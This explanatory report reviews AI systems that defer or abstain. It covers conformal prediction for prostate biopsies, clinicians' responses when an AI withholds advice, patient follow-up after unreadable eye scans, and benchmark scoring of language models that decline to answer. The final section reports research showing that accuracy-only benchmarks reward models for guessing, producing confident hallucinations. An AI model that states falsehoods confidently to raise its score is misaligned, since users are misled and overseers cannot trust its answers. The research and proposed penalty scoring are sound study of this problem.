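Suppose a developer holds out 19 cancer slides and 19 benign ones, and accepts a 10% error rate for each group. The AI gives every slide a probability of cancer. The two lowest probabilities among the 19 cancer slides are 0.04 and 0.15, so the developer rules out cancer only when a new slide scores below 0.15. If a new cancer slide resembles the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 cancer slides are ranked by probability. It scores below 0.15 only if it takes one of the bottom two places, which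 has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening.

Among the 19 benign slides, the two highest probabilities are 0.85 and 0.60. By the same reasoning, the developer rules out "benign" only above 0.60.

| Probability of cancer | Diagnoses that remain | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Benign | AI answers |
| 0.40 | Benign, cancer | Pathologist decides |
| 0.90 | Cancer | AI answers |

A set can also be empty. If the AI had separated the held-out slides better, the developer might rule out cancer for scores below 0.70 and a benign diagnosis for scores above 0.30. A new slide scoring 0.50 would then have no diagnosis left. Such a slide usually looks unlike anything in the training data and should also go to a pathologist.

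With two possible diagnoses, the method amounts to choosing two thresholds, as Cognoa did for Canvas Dx. But developers using this method base the thresholds on the shares of cancers and benign slides that the AI is allowed to get wrong, rather than on costs or predictive values. The method does not need calibrated probabilities, because only the ranking of the scores matters.

The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as the held-out ones. A new scanner, a different stain or a clinic with sicker patients can break this assumption.

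Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all cases. Suppose a laboratory accepts a 5% error rate and analyses 1,000 cases, of which 20 have a rare diagnosis. If the AI gets all 20 of those wrong and 30 of the other 980, the error rate is 5%, but every patient with the rare diagnosis gets a wrong answer. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, as in the example with 19 slides of each kind, but they need enough held-out cases of each. With only three examples of a rare cancer, the lowest error rate they could guarantee for that cancer while still allowing the AI to rule it out would be 1 in 4.

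### Prostate biopsies from Stockholm and elsewhere

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained the AI on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 to set the cut-offs, all from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial. They then tested it on six further sets of slides, with a target error rate of 0.1% for detecting cancer.

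The first test used 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners. Without conformal prediction, the AI made 14 errors, missing ten cancers and raising four false alarms. With it, the AI made one error and referred 175 biopsies (22%), including 28% of the benign ones and 14% of the cancers. That is about 13 referrals for each error avoided, if the pathologist diagnoses the referred biopsies correctly. The test compared conformal prediction with an AI that answers every case, so it doesn't show whether conformal prediction works better than two ordinary thresholds with the same referral rate.

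The single error was a missed cancer. Olsson and colleagues report it as 1 in 794, or 0.1%, but only 354 of the biopsies contained cancer, so the system missed 0.3% of cancers. A rate close to that was expected, because the researchers set separate cut-offs for cancer and benign tissue and had only 366 held-out cancers. Even with the strictest cut-off that ever rules cancer out, a new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance, also 0.3%, of scoring lower than all 366. Guaranteeing that the system misses at most 0.1% of cancers would take at least 999 held-out cancers. It might take more, because the 837 biopsies came from only 123 men, and biopsies from the same man tend to be alike.

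Grading the cancers was harder. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grades, from least to most aggressive, and often disagree. The AI alone graded 33% of the cancers differently from the study's expert. When the researchers accepted a 20% error rate, the system left the expert's grade out of its set of possible grades in 18% of cases. It gave a single correct grade in only 37%, and in 43% the set contained several grades, including the right one. Such a set can still help a pathologist because it typically contains just two grades. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the sets included 83% of the specialists' individual votes.

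Setting an acceptable error rate can also make results worse for some patients. When Olsson and colleagues accepted 33% errors for every grade, errors on the lowest grade rose from 15% with the AI alone to 28%. The AI was already good at recognising this common grade, and the looser target let the system rule it out too readily. A stricter target for that grade reduced its errors to 12%.

### New scanners and rare tissue

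The guarantee failed when the scanner or laboratory changed. To isolate the effect of the scanner, the researchers trained an AI only on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on 449 slides that they had scanned on both that brand and another. On the other brand's images, the error rate was higher than the accepted rate at every accepted rate they tried. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, where both the laboratory and the scanner were different.

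A laboratory can use this failure as a warning. Olsson and colleagues compared the system's predictions on new slides with those on the held-out ones. They needed 49 slides to detect the change of scanner, 10 to detect the differences at Karolinska and 12 at Stavanger. A laboratory could therefore spot a problem of this size within a day or two of installing a new scanner. The test can detect a change but not show how to correct it. To correct it, the laboratory would need a new set of local slides with known diagnoses.

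The last test used 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including rare cancers and harmless changes that look like cancer. The AI alone got 44 wrong (25%). With conformal prediction, the system referred 143 (80%) and made three errors, which the paper reports as 2%. But it answered only 36 cases, so 8% of its answers were wrong, far above the accepted 0.1%.

| Tissue | Biopsies | Referred | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
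|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tissue resembling cancer | 108 | 106 | 0 | 2 |
| Rare types of cancer | 71 | 37 | 33 | 1 |

The system answered two of the benign biopsies and called both cancer. Both contained Cowper's glands, normal structures near the prostate that a needle occasionally hits. The test included only six such biopsies, so the system got a third of them wrong. The separate cut-off for benign tissue could not prevent this, because it limits errors across all benign slides, and very few of those contain Cowper's glands. Referral still made the AI much safer on unusual tissue, but the system could still give an answer when the tissue was of an unfamiliar kind.

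All of these tests used stored slides, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no prospective validation. A prospective study would also have to measure how pathologists perform on the referred slides, because the researchers assumed expert accuracy when they estimated the combined result.

### Slides and scans removed before analysis

Referral rates like these cover only the slides that reached the AI. In the Paige Prostate reader study, a pathologist first excluded any slide with blur, folded tissue or other faults that made it hard to interpret. The FDA summary doesn't give the number of excluded slides. The reported sensitivity and specificity therefore apply to slides that a person has already checked, and a laboratory can't tell how many of its own slides would fail that check. Olsson and colleagues count every uncertain prediction but refer readers to an earlier paper for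 how they selected the slides.

MAVARIC collected samples from 73,266 women and excluded 429 (0.6%). Manual and assisted readings gave different final results for 1,850 of the 48,271 paired slides. About a third of these disagreements (625) were over whether the slide could be read at all, with the slide rated inadequate in one reading and negative in the other. If a study relies on one person to exclude poor slides, its answer rate may depend on who that person is.

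Radiology studies are just as inconsistent in reporting unreadable images. PRAIM did not count unreadable mammograms separately, while the study of CT scans for bladder cancer counted its technical failures. In both fields, the large screening studies account for the people who entered but often omit the number of unreadable images.

A laboratory can often rescan a blurred slide or cut a new one from the stored tissue without the patient knowing, whereas a radiographer usually has to bring the patient back to repeat an image. Pathology studies should therefore report failures both before and after rescanning, as the IDx-DR trial did for repeated photographs. The first figure measures the laboratory's extra work, and the second measures how many patients still have no result.

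Image quality control software is also becoming a separate product. In August 2026 Leica Biosystems (2026) announced FDA clearance of AI-assisted quality control software for digital slides, which it describes as an industry first. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026) reports that the software is meant to help laboratories produce high-quality images more consistently. If a laboratory runs such software before another company's cancer detector, the detector's referral rate will leave out every slide the first program rejected. The laboratory will have to combine the two counts itself to find its real answer rate.

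## What clinicians do with the cases they are handed

Researchers who estimate how well a deferral rule would work usually assume that clinicians will read the deferred cases as well as they did before the AI was introduced. The CoDoC and Stockholm biopsy studies made this assumption, and so did *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which combined AI scores with the scores radiologists had given at screening. Experiments with clinicians suggest that the assumption is only partly true, and some patients never reach a clinician.

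### Clinicians who know the AI has abstained

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 259 US clinicians online, using the cases of 45 patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together. For each patient, the clinicians read the history and test results, looked at the chest X-ray, rated how likely each of the three conditions was, and chose treatments. At least four doctors had reviewed each patient's medical record to provide the reference standard.

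Every clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The researchers picked which predictions to hide instead of using a real abstention rule. They hid 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, a group in which it was right only about 10% of the time. The table covers only these 28.

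| | No AI | AI's advice shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Unnecessary treatments, when it was absent | 38% | 53% | 40% |

The last two columns show how much harm the researchers prevented by hiding the AI's bad advice. When the AI abstained, diagnostic accuracy was eight percentage points higher and false diagnoses were half as common. Missed diagnoses were no less common, so the whole benefit came from fewer false diagnoses.

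Comparing the last column with the first tests the assumption behind deferral rules. Overall diagnostic accuracy was almost the same, but clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed 46% of conditions, compared with 39% when they had no AI. They also failed to treat 35% more of the patients who needed treatment. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. For a patient with pneumonia, an AI that abstained on pneumonia may therefore have been worse than no AI.

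This second comparison is weaker than the first because clinicians always did the cases without AI before the others, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later answers. The clinicians also saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions. A high score for heart failure next to a blank for pneumonia may make heart failure look like the whole explanation, whatever the message says. To separate this effect from the effect of the message, researchers would need a third group in which they hid the same predictions but showed no message.

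Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician in the abstention group confirm that a deferral meant the AI might or might not have predicted that the condition was present. Some may still have taken a deferral as mild reassurance, which would explain why missed diagnoses rose while false ones fell. The researchers also suggest that deferrals made cases seem harder and prompted slower reasoning, which some research links to more errors. This explanation is less convincing because average difficulty ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, and slower reasoning would not obviously increase missed diagnoses while reducing false ones.

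Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy most among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than doctors. Their diagnostic accuracy was 72% without AI, 51% with wrong advice and 66% when the AI abstained. For doctors, the figures were 65%, 59% and 63%. Both groups missed more diagnoses after an abstention than without AI, but the researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance.

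A real abstention rule would probably help less than the experiment suggests. The researchers already knew which predictions were bad, whereas a real rule hides uncertain predictions, many of which are right. Hiding the correct ones deprives clinicians of useful help. In cases where the AI was mostly correct, seeing its predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85%.

No replication with clinicians seems to have appeared. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs and deferral also reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. But those participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites the clinical study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". This fairly summarizes the comparison with no AI, but hiding wrong advice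 did remove errors compared with showing it.

### A reading list without the easy cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a clinician reads. Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 have cancer. The AI removes 600 easy scans, all of them normal, so the remaining 400 contain all 10 cancers and prevalence rises from 1% to 2.5%. A radiologist reading all 1,000 scans would have found eight of the cancers and raised 50 false alarms. Only six of those false alarms would have been on the scans the AI removed.

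| | All 1,000 scans | Remaining 400, same decisions | Remaining 400, readier to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 50 of 990 | 44 of 390 | 60 of 390 |
| Specificity | 95% | 89% | 85% |
| Women recalled | 58 | 52 | 69 |

In the second column the radiologist makes the same decision about every scan as before. Her specificity still falls from 95% to 89%, because the AI has removed the healthy women who were easiest to clear. A hospital that compared her with the old benchmark might wrongly conclude that she had become less careful. In the third column she also becomes more willing to recall women. She finds one more cancer, but more women come back for tests than when she read all 1,000 scans.

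In laboratory experiments described in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even if they could look for as long as they liked. Radiologists might therefore be more likely to spot a cancer when cancers make up more of the list they are reading.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested how cancer prevalence affects radiologists' readings, using 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. Three radiologists then read the same images as one list, without AI and without knowing the proportion of cancers. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the healthy ones, so false alarms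 rose from 6 to 124 among the 379 healthy women.

The direction of that change is believable, but a screening programme should not expect a change of that size. Cancers made up 50% of the study's list, compared with 2.5% in the example. The study radiologists also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which often help to dismiss a harmless finding, and they knew that their decisions would not bring any woman back for tests. Two of the three radiologists co-wrote the paper.

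Recall rates in real programmes have changed much less. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that they fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one, with no clear change in MASAI or PRAIM. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies of triage and found 11% fewer recalls, with cancer detection about the same. These figures cover everyone screened, so a fall in recalls among women whose scans the AI rated as low risk could hide a rise among the women it referred.

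### How much better would radiologists have to become?

If the AI also removes some scans that contain cancer, radiologists could make up for them by finding more of the cancers in the scans that remain. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, calculated what this would take, using 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre. The table shows two of the limits they considered for removing scans. The last row is calculated from their counts.

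| | 36% of scans removed | 75% of scans removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer prevalence in the remaining scans | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Removed cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Remaining cancers that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |
| Share of these they must now find to break even | 23% | More than 100% |

If 75% of scans were removed, radiologists could not make up the loss even by finding every remaining cancer. With 36% removed, they would need to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had previously missed. Bernstein and colleagues assume, for illustration, that radiologists would find 30% of the 129, which would more than cover the loss, but they stress that the true figure is unknown. It may well be lower, because removing 36% of scans raises prevalence only from 0.8% to 1.1%, which gives radiologists little reason to read differently. If radiologists found only 10% of the previously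 missed cancers, they would recover about 13, and the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before.

Bernstein and colleagues call for a study in which radiologists read the same images without AI and then with different shares of the scans removed. Until someone runs one, a hospital is guessing if it assumes that its radiologists will find enough additional cancers in the remaining scans to offset those missed in the scans its AI removes.

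### Fatigue and long sessions

Another argument for removing normal scans is that reading hundreds of them dulls attention. Psychologists call a decline in detection over time a vigilance decrement. Researchers first saw it in radar operators during the Second World War.

In breast screening, the best evidence shows no decline in cancer detection as readers work longer without a break. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts. As the experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, they kept finding cancer at the same rate, became faster, and wanted to recall fewer women (3.2%, down from 4.7%). A smaller Norwegian study, which they cite, found a slight drop in cancers detected and a larger drop in false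 alarms.

Removing easy scans therefore may not improve detection by reducing fatigue, because detection in England did not decline during a session. It could even raise recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a long session affects readers much as low prevalence does, making them less willing to call something cancer. If a run of normal scans causes this, readers given shorter lists with a higher proportion of cancers would stay closer to the higher recall rate seen at the start of a session. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between that rate and the later one amounts to 28,400 recalls.

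The remaining scans may also be more tiring. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that vigilance declines faster when a task is demanding and the signals are faint, and the English readers had plenty of easy scans between the difficult ones. The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of scans removed. At the median times in PRAIM, 16 seconds for an easy scan and 30 for an uncertain one, removing 600 easy scans from 1,000 saves about 44% of the reading time. Radiologists given as many scans per hour as before would have to work much faster.

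### Patients who never reach the clinician

In breast screening, a scan that the AI refers stays in the radiologist's queue. After a failed eye photograph in primary care, the patient usually has to go somewhere else, and many don't go.

One way to reduce that problem is to do as much as possible during the first visit. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* (Mehra, Softing and colleagues, 2022) studied this approach in 1,052 consecutive adults in primary care. Staff photographed their eyes without dilation and ran IDx-DR on the images. If the images were unreadable, staff dilated the patient's pupils with drops, took new photographs and ran the software again. A human reader also checked every image.

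Judging by the IDx-DR trial and the Karlsburg study, pupil-dilating drops probably resolve more indeterminate results than a human reader does. A human reader can also catch the software's mistakes and notice other diseases. A patient whose lens is too cloudy for a readable image needs an examination in person.

Many patients with indeterminate results don't see the clinician they are referred to. In *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh*, about a third of eye examinations were indeterminate, and the programme told these patients to see an ophthalmologist. Only 33.8% did so within a year. Of those who went, 63.5% had a significant finding such as cataract or glaucoma, and 18.4% had retinopathy that threatened their sight. Out of every 100 patients with an indeterminate result, then, about six learned that they had sight-threatening retinopathy. If it was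 equally common among those who didn't go, another 12 had it and did not find out. The true number may be lower, since people who have noticed a vision problem are more likely to keep an appointment.

Serious disease was less common in a telemedicine programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 799 patients with ungradable images who later had a dilated examination. At most about 6% had a recorded diagnosis of severe or proliferative retinopathy or of macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina). Another 24% had retinopathy of unrecorded severity, so the real figure could be higher. Clinics that want to know how urgent their own indeterminate results are will have to follow up the patients who receive them.

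Attendance was also poor after AI screening. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* confirmed attendance for only 9 of the 64 people referred, and five went to facilities with no eye care. The harvest was the most common reason for not going. An Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, referred 28 people, nine of them because of ungradable images. The researchers reached 15, of whom nine had attended. Five people said they had forgotten they were referred.

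Patients with a positive result do not always see a specialist either. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care*, 29% of patients who screened positive went to the retina specialist. Patients with an unreadable photograph have even less reason to take a day off work for an appointment, because nobody has told them that anything is wrong.

Low attendance lowers a device's sensitivity in practice, because a patient with retinopathy whose case nobody takes over goes untreated, just as if the device had reported a healthy eye. If only 34% of the patients with unreadable photographs in the IDx-DR trial had seen a specialist, as in Pittsburgh, sensitivity would have been 84.8%, just below the trial's threshold, instead of the 88.0% calculated earlier for full attendance.

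### What the message should contain

Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were told that the decision was theirs, but not why the AI had abstained or what to do next. A more useful message might read: "Pneumonia not assessed because the X-ray is blurred. This does not rule pneumonia out. Repeat the X-ray or judge from the other findings." No one has tested whether such wording would prevent missed diagnoses, but researchers could do so cheaply by showing each version to half of the clinicians in a similar survey.

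The reason for a referral matters most when it changes what the clinician should do, such as whether to take another photograph. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had it and 28% still had ungradable images. A message that recommends only another photograph could leave many of these patients without a result.

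Showing the AI's score gives clinicians more information but is riskier, because the AI is by its own measure unreliable on deferred cases and clinicians may follow it anyway. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues repeated their study with an AI's scores and marks on the images, one reader withdrew 102 of 251 positive readings. Seventy of those women were healthy, but 32 had cancer. Some readings would have changed without AI, since the two sessions were six weeks apart. A sensible precaution is to reveal the score only after the clinician has recorded a first opinion, as Vara's software does with its alerts.

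Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose a "humble" AI that would disclose low confidence and prompt the doctor to gather more information before deciding (Medical Economics, *MIT researchers say 'humble' artificial intelligence systems could prevent medical errors*, 2026). Doctors would then have a next step when the AI defers, which might counter the tendency to treat a missing result as reassuring. The prompts could also lead to many unnecessary tests if the AI were often unsure.

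The next step for patients should be an appointment at a clinic that can examine their eyes. The best attendance figure comes from *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Of 25 participants who received a positive AI result and help with referral, 16 (64%) completed an eye appointment within six months, compared with 22% of the control group. The trial can't separate the effect of the help from that of the positive result, which a patient with an unreadable photograph would not have.

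Written information alone may not be enough to ensure follow-up. CERA's *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial* describes a trial with more than 860 participants, each of whom received a printout with a code linking to their results. The researchers still listed better follow-up among the improvements needed. In a study in northern India, *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, researchers sent people with ungradable images to the district hospital and telephoned them a month later to check whether they had gone. Such a call gives the clinic a second chance to book the appointment.

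The clinic also needs to record what it finds. Scotland's screening programme examined patients with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, when photography failed. For years it did not routinely enter the findings in its central database, so 7.6% of the people screened appeared there with an ungradable image and no further result. The database did not show which of them had seen an eye specialist.

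## How general-purpose models are scored when they decline to answer

When a general-purpose model answers a test question with "I don't know", most scoring systems treat the reply the same as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. The team includes researchers from OpenAI.

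### Why guessing always pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right. A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets none. If a model has a 10% chance of getting somebody's birthday right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and declining scores zero. Guessing would still score higher if the chance were 1%. A developer who keeps the version of a model with the highest accuracy will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

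Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025 and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it declined more often.

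Some hallucinations start when developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, this training produces false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching the model to decline to answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would do badly on almost any benchmark that measures accuracy.

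### Confidence targets and penalties

The proposed remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, how sure it should be before it answers. The confidence target t is a probability. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

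To see why this penalty matches the target, let p be the model's chance of being right. If it answers, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Declining scores zero, so answering improves a model's expected score only if p − t(1 − p)/(1 − t) is above zero, where p is the probability that the answer is right and t is the confidence target. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 0.75, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

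Chow's reject option uses the same mathematics, with losses in place of points. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the scoring rule. Earlier tests mostly applied penalties during scoring without telling the model, so it could not adjust. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and told candidates so in advance. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala uses the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that declines whenever its confidence falls below the target, whatever the target is.

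A test can also reward declining instead of penalising errors. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. This version ranks models in the same order but gives different totals. At t = 0.75, a model that declined all of 1,000 questions would get 750 points instead of zero.

### Three models on the same 1,000 questions

In this invented example, Model A answers everything, Model B declines 300 questions and Model C answers only 50.

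| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 665 | 50 |
| Wrong | 200 | 35 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 300 | 950 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 80% | 66.5% | 5% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Points at t = 0.5 | 600 | 630 | 50 |
| Points at t = 0.75 | 200 | 560 | 50 |
| Points at t = 0.9 | −1,000 | 350 | 50 |

Model A has higher plain accuracy, but Model B scores higher at all three targets in the table. The order changes at t = 0.45 because Model A has 135 more right answers and 165 more wrong ones than Model B, as if it had answered 300 extra questions and got 45% of them right. Those extra answers are worth having only if the person asking would accept a 45% chance of being right.

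Model C, like a diagnostic device that answers only the easiest cases, is perfectly accurate on the questions it answers. With a penalty for errors, it scores 50 points, because the 950 questions it declined earn nothing. It would outscore Model B only if the target t were above about 0.946. At t = 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points, so Model B's 35 errors cancel out its 665 right answers.

### What penalties change for real models

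Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which version of a model a developer would choose. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on four models, with and without a check in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The percentages of wrong answers below come from subtracting the paper's penalised scores from its accuracy figures.

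| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each wrong answer lost 1 point, the check raised all four scores. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but with the penalty it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4 because it had declined about a third of the questions.

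Telling the models how the test would score non-answers helped even without the check. At the same penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still overconfident. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so these figures are better evidence about the scoring rules than about which company has the best model.

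### Which benchmarks penalise wrong answers

In June 2025 the same team looked at ten benchmarks that featured on prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert or academic knowledge
- MATH and Omni-MATH, which test mathematics
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
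- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software

SWE-bench, for instance, gives a faulty repair the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find a repair. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. The published version of the survey, from April 2026, reports the same pattern.

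A few newer measures penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, reports a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of factual questions from industry and academic fields that models must answer from memory. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, scores a wrong answer lower than a non-answer.

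GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached a record accuracy of 57% on this benchmark but had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. The site gives rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answers wrongly or declines. For GPT-5.5 these made up 43% of all questions, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. The rate does not reflect how many questions a model answers correctly, so in the invented example the nearly useless Model C would have a rate of 0%, compared with about 10% for Model B and 100% for Model A. The three real rates are from spring 2026, and developers release new models every few months.

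Other benchmarks include questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes two people of different religions fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Nothing in the text identifies the bomber, so the right answer is that the model can't tell. A model could get full marks on such questions by declining to answer every question, so a useful test also needs questions that the model should answer.

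Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests will change much while the best-known benchmarks reward guessing, because a more cautious model will still rank lower on those benchmarks. They propose adding stated penalties for wrong answers to the existing benchmarks instead. This would take little work because only the instructions and scoring would change.

### Training a model to know when it is right

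Even a model that is given the target can follow it only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. Next-word training encourages accurate estimates because it uses a logarithmic loss, which is −ln(q) when the model gave the correct outcome a probability of q. The average loss is lowest when the model assigns the true probability. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a model that always assigns it 70% has an average loss of 0.61. Assigning 50% raises the loss to 0.69, and assigning 95% raises it to 0.93 because the loss is so large in the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with GPT-4, an older model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-word training. Its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

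Tang and Chen used a logarithmic loss to train a medical model, OmniMed-Jev, to give calibrated probabilities. The model receives a list of possible answers and assigns a probability to each, instead of writing its answer as text. They compared it with a version of the same 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same images to write its answers. In three of four kinds of task, OmniMed-Jev reduced the error in the stated probabilities by a factor of 9 to 126, and its answers were about as accurate. In the fourth, counting cells, the version that wrote its answers did better. Each kind of task had at most 200 test cases. OmniMed-Jev also learned from more detailed labels and had an extra trained component, so the new output format may not explain the whole improvement.

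A well-calibrated model can still fail to decline the right questions. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. A confidence target avoids this problem because the score depends on whether the model answers, not on its stated confidence.

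### Medical exam questions with a key fact removed

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models decline medical questions that lack essential information. They took about 1,000 questions from MedQA, which draws on professional licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important fact from each question, then tested models on the original and altered versions, with and without an extra option to abstain.

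Adding the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty much more than removing the key fact did. Asking models to reason step by step or showing them worked examples had little effect on how often they abstained. The Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their "thinking" mode on. The researchers note that this agrees with results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions on which reasoning models did poorly.

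Annotators reviewed 50 questions to check whether the models abstained at the right times. They judged 49 of the altered versions and decided that a clinician should abstain on 38.

| | Model abstained | Model answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators thought abstention right | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Annotators thought an answer possible | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 42 | 49 |

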